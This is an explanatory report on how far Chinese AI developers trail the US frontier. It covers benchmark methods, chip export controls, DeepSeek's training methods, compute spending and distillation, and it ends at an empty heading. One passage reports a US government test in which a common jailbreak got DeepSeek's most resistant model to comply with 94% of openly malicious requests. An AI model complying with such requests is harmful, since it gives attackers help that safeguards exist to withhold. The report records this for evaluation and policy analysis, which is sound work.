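# Prospects and consequences of a Chinese developer reaching the AI capability frontier

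## What the frontier is and how distance from it is measured

The strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models have so far come from companies in the United States. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release models that match American models from some months earlier. Since October 2022 they have worked under US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Whether one of them could catch up matters commercially, and it also matters for safety, because the most capable models can do the most damage, through misuse or through actions their developers did not intend, and developers differ in how carefully they test and protect what they build. Any forecast has to start from the present gap between the two countries, and published estimates of it disagree. In spring 2026 a Stanford University report described the gap as "effectively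 closed", while a US government testing centre put it at about eight months.

### The developers and the terms

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. The public frontier counts only released models. At the start of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, set the public frontier. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists its score on the firm's Intelligence Index as 65, the highest of any model. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second as of 17 November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59).

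On the Chinese side there is no such fixed group of leaders. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sets three American champions against a rotating cast of dozens. The best known are:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, which makes the Qwen models
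- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, which makes the Kimi models
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 and which makes the GLM models
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, which makes the Hunyuan models
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which makes the Seed models

Since 2023, models from Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance have each ranked first among Chinese models on one popular leaderboard. The usual measures therefore compare countries, using the best US and best Chinese models on a given date, whichever companies made them. A single Chinese company is often further behind the best US model than this national comparison shows.

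Distance from the frontier can be stated as a capability lag or a score gap. The capability lag is the time between the first US model reaching a given level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. The score gap is the difference, in points or per cent, between the best US and best Chinese models on one date. A Chinese developer reaches parity when its best model equals the best US model across most important abilities on the same date, which is a much stricter condition than first place on one leaderboard.

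Three more terms matter for how a developer reaches the frontier and what happens if it does. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run models. A model has open weights if anyone can download its learned parameters, run them and modify them. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models this way, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Frontier safety practice is what a developer does about catastrophic risks. It includes testing for dangerous abilities, setting thresholds and safeguards, researching alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), protecting against theft, and publishing results.

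### Epoch AI's index: how long ago was the US here?

A single test stops being useful for comparing good models once they all score close to 100%, which often happens within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 tests, or benchmarks, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's score on the benchmark is then

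$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores climb as capability rises past that point. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores already on record; in the paper these were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit also links models that have no test in common.

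The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

To convert points to months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and finds the last date on which the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. At the end of 2025, for example, the best Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored about 145. The leading US model had been Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a score of 144, until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 with a score of almost 147. The lag on 31 December was therefore about eight and a half months. From 2023 to December 2025, Epoch found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The maximum dates from May 2024,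 when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

A lag calculated this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. A new US model immediately widens the score gap but does not change the lag on the day of release. Two people can therefore describe the same release differently and both be correct, one reporting a wider gap and the other an unchanged lag.

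The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up, so a lag figure is hard to interpret without the rule behind it. In May 2026 Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. This is close to a comparison of China with the US, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the US frontier models are closed. Epoch resampled its test data many times and counted an open model as level with an older leading closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under that lenient rule, the average lag since January was four months. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be strictly higher, the lag was six months. The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, which suggests a lag of more than eight months, since that is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

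### CAISI's scale: the odds of solving a task

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests American and Chinese models, works with individual tasks, whereas Epoch works with whole benchmarks. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI (2026) gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes the model solves the task with probability $\sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$. This is nearly Epoch's formula, but without the slopes.

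CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1. In spring 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro had 800 points on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. The formula predicts that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

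CAISI measures the lag by finding an earlier US model of similar ability. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In its charts, CAISI calls a model "frontier" if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country, so a "PRC frontier" model can be well short of the frontier as defined above.

CAISI's figures have an advantage over many others because CAISI runs the tests itself. It downloads the open weights, runs them on its own servers, and gives every model the same software tools and the same limits on how much text it may process. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of the benchmarks are not public.

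### Votes, and an example from spring 2026

Preference leaderboards do without test questions. On the best known, Arena, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model is rated $d$ points above another, the expected share of comparisons that it wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

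The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), used Arena to compare US and Chinese models. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report gave the US lead as 39 points, or 2.7%. The Next Web (2026) identifies Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview as a ByteDance model.

With $d = 39$ the formula gives 0.556, so users would prefer Claude's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56% of comparisons, a modest advantage.

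The 2.7%, however, is 39 divided by 1,464, and an Elo scale has no natural zero, so the percentage is as arbitrary as a percentage of a Celsius temperature. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, expected win rates would not change, but the same 39-point lead would become 8.4% (39 divided by 464). Adding 1,000 points would make it 1.6%.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. The Next Web compared the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the older figures are differences in benchmark scores, which have a zero, unlike the scale behind the 2.7%. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* later reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June 2026. That estimate and the 2.7% for March are on different scales, so the higher figure does not show that China fell back.

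A 56% win rate and an eight-month lag can describe the same spring partly because the first concerns ByteDance's model and the second DeepSeek's. The two measures also use different units. A 400-point difference means ten times the odds of winning a vote against a rival on Arena's scale, and ten times the odds of solving a task on CAISI's. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the vote depends on style or chance. These have less influence on whether a model solves a hard programming task.

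The Arena gap can also be converted into time. Stanford HAI gives the top US rating as 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a rise of about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap equals roughly five months of progress, which is too much to call "effectively closed". The conversion is crude because it assumes steady progress and stable ratings, but it suggests that most of the apparent conflict with CAISI comes from the choice of unit.

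### What all three measures miss

Epoch AI, CAISI and Arena mostly compare models that the public can use, but US companies also have finished models that they haven't released. Epoch says its estimate may be too low partly because the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, for example, which is marked as unreleased and has no index score.

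The size of the error depends on how long each side waits to release a finished model. Suppose a US company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in November and releases it immediately. The measured lag is six months, but the real lag is ten. If the Chinese company had finished its model in September and still released it in November, the real lag would be eight months. Outsiders seldom know either delay. Unreleased models matter most if AI systems take over a growing share of the research that produces their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A company can use its best model for that research without selling access to it.

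Developers can also tune their models to public tests by training on similar questions, or on the questions themselves, which raises scores more than general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the Chinese lag look shorter than it is. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with this, since the tests that DeepSeek chose to report put the model level with US models only two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for both a public and a private test of software engineering. On the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%. Tuning may not fully explain the wider gap on PortBench, because that test may also be harder and so better at separating strong models.

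A change that Artificial Analysis (2026) made to its index in October has the same ambiguity. The firm gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers, and the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. But the firm also replaced several tests with harder ones in that revision, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from privacy alone.

Developers can similarly tune models to win votes. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argued that companies could privately test several variants of a model on Arena, and found that training on Arena-style conversations improved results on tests derived from Arena.

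The last difficulty is that a model's abilities are uneven, and a single number averages out the differences. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a US model from six months earlier, December 2025, but similar in hacking ability to one from four months earlier, February 2026. The lag also varied within hacking. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, relays results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that put GLM-5.2 about 4.3 months behind on short, narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack that required chaining many steps together. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding in July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment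 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the US leaders at hacking.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully represent a model. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding test and lower on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reworks Epoch's approach to give each model four scores, including one for scientific knowledge and one for agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

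The leading US models are uneven as well. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. The best US model therefore differs by field, and a Chinese developer could catch up in one field long before another. The fields that matter most for catastrophic risk are hacking, biology and AI research, which a leaderboard of general preferences measures only indirectly.

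## October 2022 to December 2025: chip export controls, DeepSeek-R1 and a lag of months

The US Department of Commerce announced its chip export controls on 7 October 2022. Analysts in Washington expected them to hold Chinese AI back for a long time. Three years later, Chinese developers were only months behind. DeepSeek's R1 model did the most to change expectations, and it set off an argument about whether the controls had failed.

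### What the controls restricted

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced the aim three weeks earlier. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the US had previously sought to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in key technologies, but that in advanced logic and memory chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules for the Commerce Department, repeated the phrase when it briefed the public on the controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). The formal justification was military. BIS wrote in the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that China was using advanced computing for weapons design, surveillance and military decision-making.

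The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the main restrictions:

- Sellers needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. Officials reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", so this was a ban in practice.
- Exporters needed a licence for items going to Chinese supercomputers.
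- Exporters needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or comparably advanced memory chips.
- US citizens and companies needed a licence to help such factories, and exporters needed one to supply parts for Chinese-made chipmaking equipment.

The limit on chips applied only to those that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, as Gregory Allen explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The data-exchange condition exempted processors for games consoles, which don't work in large clusters. It also let very fast chips be exported if their links to other chips were slow enough. Nvidia, the US company behind about 95% of AI chip sales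 in China, designed the A800 and H800 to fit the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later. It dropped the data-exchange condition and added a limit on performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Officials said the new limit would cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. The chip rule took effect on 16 November 2023 and also covered sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS only asked for comments on cloud rental, which lets a company use chips abroad without buying them.

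In the next large revision, on 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign buyers. By then, one of BIS's two stated primary objectives was to slow China's development of advanced AI because of AI's military potential.

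### Forecasts of a long lead

Allen expected the 2022 controls to be effective mostly because of their impact on chip manufacturing. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. The new rules cut even that production line off from US equipment, spare parts and repair staff. China couldn't easily build its own equipment, because the controls also covered the components. Allen described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". *Seismic Shift*, another paper from the same think tank, CSIS, said the aim was to limit Chinese microelectronics "for the foreseeable future".

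However, the eight-year gap was between chip factories. It implies a lead of years in AI models only if developers need the newest chips to build competitive models and Chinese developers don't have them.

CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* made the boldest forecast. US companies had designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres, so losing access to those chips could put China's "entire future as an AI superpower in jeopardy". That had not happened by the end of 2025, but China had not fully lost access to US chips either, so the forecast had not been properly tested.

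Allen set out to answer critics of the first chip restrictions, who predicted that a ban would hurt Chinese data centre companies in the short term but later help Chinese chip designers by sending them Nvidia's customers. Up to 2025 this prediction had a mixed record. By June 2025 engineers could run DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes, but DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia chips.

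*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), published in April by the House Select Committee on the CCP, quoted an unnamed US AI executive who rejected talk of an 18-month US lead and put it "closer to three months". Both figures fall outside Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months for 2023 to 2025, though three months is closer to it.

### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

The expectation of a long US lead looked reasonable until spring 2024, since Chinese developers took 14 months, until May 2024, to pass GPT-4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's own paper, described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading US models of 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, training V3 took about a sixth as many operations as training GPT-4.

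Most of the saving came from using only part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Many of them sit in 256 small sub-networks per layer, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router picks the eight experts that best match it, and one shared expert always runs. Only 37 billion parameters are then active, about one in 18, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) notes. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is

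$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four when the training program corrects it. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, $C$ is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $3.4 \times 10^{24}$. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the same training would have needed $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly three times Epoch's figure for GPT-4.

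DeepSeek also compressed the model's working memory. To write each new token, a model of this type looks back at all the earlier ones, and it normally stores two long sets of numbers for each, called keys and values. V3 stores a much shorter vector instead,

$$c_t = W^{DKV} h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal representation of token $t$ and $W^{DKV}$ is a learned matrix that shrinks it. Other learned matrices rebuild the keys and values from $c_t$ when the model needs them. This cuts the stored memory by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The saving comes mainly when the model generates text, and R1 generates a great deal of it.

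DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers. They take half the memory and are faster to process, but are less precise. DeepSeek called V3 the first demonstration that this works in training an extremely large model. Its engineers also scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them, which avoided most of the waiting time. This made slow links between chips less of a handicap. Under the 2022 rule, slow links were supposed to make chips like the H800 less useful for AI.

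R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, meaning trial and error with rewards. It trained on questions whose answers a program could check, by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics and by running the code against tests in programming. DeepSeek therefore didn't need people to write out worked solutions or a second AI model to grade the answers.

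For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared each answer's reward with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's 16 rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one $A = -0.58$. The program makes the steps that led to the correct answers more likely and the others less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

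R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more general training data and a second round of reinforcement learning. The method works best where a program can check answers, which is possible for mathematics and code but not for most writing or judgement.

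### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, and the main stage of training took under two months.

| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
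| Final training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is the cost of renting the chips for one successful training run, at a price DeepSeek assumed. The company excluded its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a cluster, for developers that have to buy one. Nor does the table include the cost of training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. The total doesn't leave out the cost of repeated crashes, however, since DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart the run from an earlier point.

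A company could therefore reproduce V3 from the published recipe for about $5.6 million in compute, but developing the model without that recipe would cost far more.

### The lag in 2025

Epoch AI's seven-month average for 2023 to 2025 does not show how much the scores moved during 2025. R1 scored 139 in January, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 145 in July, about two points below Grok 4, which the US company xAI had released earlier that month. The best Chinese score then hardly changed for the rest of the year. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V3.2 all scored within a point of 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November. Epoch's margins of error are often three points or more either way, so the two-point gap in July could be noise, but the nine-point gap in November is less likely to be.

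A Stanford report with data up to 2024 found that the US lead in model quality had disappeared, according to Scientific American. In 2023 the best Chinese models had been nearly 20 percentage points behind on one benchmark. CAISI's tests in late 2025 help explain how both that finding and Epoch's lag could be right. The first evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covered three DeepSeek models and four US ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* added the Moonshot model, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

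| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

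On general knowledge the four models are practically level, and on one mathematics test Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5. The US lead shows up in hacking, where GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many Cybench tasks as either Chinese model, although DeepSeek had released V3.1 in the same month as GPT-5. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed American AI dominating, which fits the hacking scores much better than the knowledge scores. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. That is true of Cybench, where the two models scored the same, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench.

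CAISI also found that one US model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks at 35% lower cost on average. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most resistant model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

### Did R1 show that the controls had failed?

R1 scored about two points below Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month later and, by Epoch AI's estimate, took about eight times as much compute to train. Needing less compute lets a company compete with fewer chips, and the controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to save compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after October 2022 Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, relative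 to American research. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese developers also increased their copying of open language-model projects much more than US developers did. These are associations, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the 2022 rule, which would have drawn researchers everywhere towards ways of running language models with less compute.

Others argued that the controls had not yet taken effect, because DeepSeek had its chips before the rules tightened. This is possible, since the H800 was legal to sell to China until 16 November 2023, more than a year before V3 appeared, and 2,048 chips is a modest order. The December 2024 rules came too late to affect V3. If DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were legal, R1 is evidence against the 2022 rule, which exempted chips with slow links, but doesn't test the 2023 rule. If it got some of them later, enforcement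 failed. The House committee offered another explanation, that DeepSeek appeared to have used stolen US technology. If so, R1's quality is weaker evidence of what Chinese developers could do by themselves, whatever chips they had.

A ban on sales also works slowly, because the chips already in China keep running. If a Chinese company and a US rival start with the same number of chips, and only the rival's stock doubles every year, the rival has twice as many after one year and eight times as many after three. If the controls worked this way, the gap should have widened during 2025.

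There are some signs that it did. One, besides the scores, is that Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for the leading Chinese open-weight models rose only from $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for V3 to $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ for Kimi K2 Thinking eleven months later. Both are well below the $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4, from early 2023. The estimate for Qwen3-Max is higher, at $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, but Epoch labels it speculative. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for models that are cheap to run, and the best Chinese score still rose by several points in the same eleven months. Chinese companies had also not been cut off completely, because Nvidia sold them the H20, another chip for the Chinese market, until new US licensing requirements in 2025 left it with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock.

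A delay in the controls' effect therefore explains R1 better than outright failure does, although the evidence that they were having an effect by late 2025 is weak. Neither explanation supports the hope of a multi-year lead. At the end of 2025 the lag was about eight and a half months, longer than average but well short of the 14 months it had reached in May 2024.

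## January to June 2026: how developers with less compute stayed close

A lag of about eight months is surprisingly short given how little Chinese developers spend on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculated that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Events in the first half of 2026 showed several ways a developer with less compute can follow closely, and some reasons why following is easier than leading.

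### The compute gap in dollars

MiniMax and Z.ai are the usual comparison because both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Anthropic's figures are less certain because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's projections.

| Company and period | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,700 million |
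| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million |

The periods differ, so the totals can't be compared directly. If the two Chinese companies had kept spending at the same rate all year, Anthropic's total would be about 11 times their combined total, or about seven times for research and training alone. The true ratios may be lower, because Z.ai's spending was rising steeply. It spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, about $183 million of it in the last six months. The gap between Anthropic and either company alone is much larger.

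Larger Chinese companies have more money but also face larger rivals. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Chan blamed both export controls and a shortage of capital, so lifting the controls would still leave the shortage in place.

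Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January that US labs had ten to a hundred times more compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He also said that serving users took up most of the compute in China, which left little for research. But according to their 2025 accounts, the start-ups Z.ai and MiniMax used about 5% and about 20% of their compute spending to serve users, compared with 40% at Anthropic. Lin's point about serving users probably applies more to Alibaba, which has a huge customer base, than to the start-ups.

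### Published methods, efficient designs, staff and rented chips

A method for saving compute narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap remains. Epoch AI used this test to judge the ways of catching up, and most did poorly.

Copying published methods could save a follower money because most research spending goes on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training of the models it released. A follower that could skip every experiment could therefore match those final runs with about a tenth of the budget. In practice, followers can't skip nearly that much. Final runs took up 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax,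 or about 12% at MiniMax if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies and had wide margins of error.

Copying also takes time. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own reasoning models within months, including R1. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress during that time. The leader can also copy others, especially Chinese developers, who publish so much of their work.

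DeepSeek's V4, which came out in late April 2026, shows the borrowing and the publishing together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes training most of the model with Muon, an algorithm that outside researchers had published, and steadying the training with a technique for which it cites OpenAI. DeepSeek's own contribution was mainly a cheaper way of handling long texts. The larger version, V4 Pro, alternates two kinds of layer:

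- One kind merges the stored information on every four tokens into a single entry. For each new token, the model scores all the entries cheaply and then reads only the 1,024 most relevant.
- The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of them.

In a text of a million tokens, the model therefore reads 1,024 of about 250,000 entries in the first kind of layer and about 7,800 entries in the second, plus the most recent tokens in full. DeepSeek estimated that at this length V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the stored memory that V3.2 needed. These savings are valuable to a company short of chips, but any US company that reads the report can use the same methods.

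Skilled staff are a strength for China, although the US attracts many of them. Chan noted that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. However, most of those who go to US institutions stay there, and a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reported that DeepSeek has also lost core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Those moves hurt DeepSeek but don't affect the comparison between China and the US, because the researchers still work for Chinese developers.

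A company that rents computing power doesn't have to buy chips, and the chips it rents abroad may be better than any it could import. MiniMax does all its research on rented cloud computers, and Z.ai does most of its research that way. ChinaTalk described other Chinese labs as relying on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while DeepSeek was under more pressure to prove that Chinese chips were good enough. DeepSeek's attempt to move its training from Nvidia to Huawei chips helped to delay V4, and it probably ended up training the model on Nvidia chips. The company then announced that "constraints on high-end compute" limited its V4 Pro service and that it expected to cut prices once Huawei delivered new machines in the second half of the year.

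### How distillation works

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, is the only method that Epoch AI expected to help followers much more than leaders. A leader has no better model to learn from. A typical version has four steps:

1. The developer of the weaker model (the student) collects questions or tasks in areas where it wants to improve.
2. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning or the intermediate steps.
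3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the teacher's code against tests.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

In the last step, the training program tries to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to that token. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 1%, that word adds 4.6 to the total. At 90% it adds only 0.1. The program adjusts the student's parameters until the teacher's words are no longer surprising.

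Distillation is efficient because each answer contains a complete worked solution. In the trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1, a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its attempts fail. A model trained on a teacher model's solution can learn from that question immediately. Distillation also takes little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens of examples, roughly one eight-thousandth of the 33 trillion tokens in V4 Pro's main training. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting millions of conversations from Claude, and Epoch AI estimated that these could amount to 100 billion tokens.

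A stricter version of distillation uses more than the teacher's text. To make V4, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in fields like mathematics and programming, then distilled them into one student model. The student wrote its own answers, and at every token the training program compared the student's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those of the relevant specialist. This corrects the mistakes that the student itself makes. The method requires the teacher's full probabilities, which DeepSeek had because it owned the teachers, but which a customer of a closed model doesn't normally get.

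### What distillation transfers

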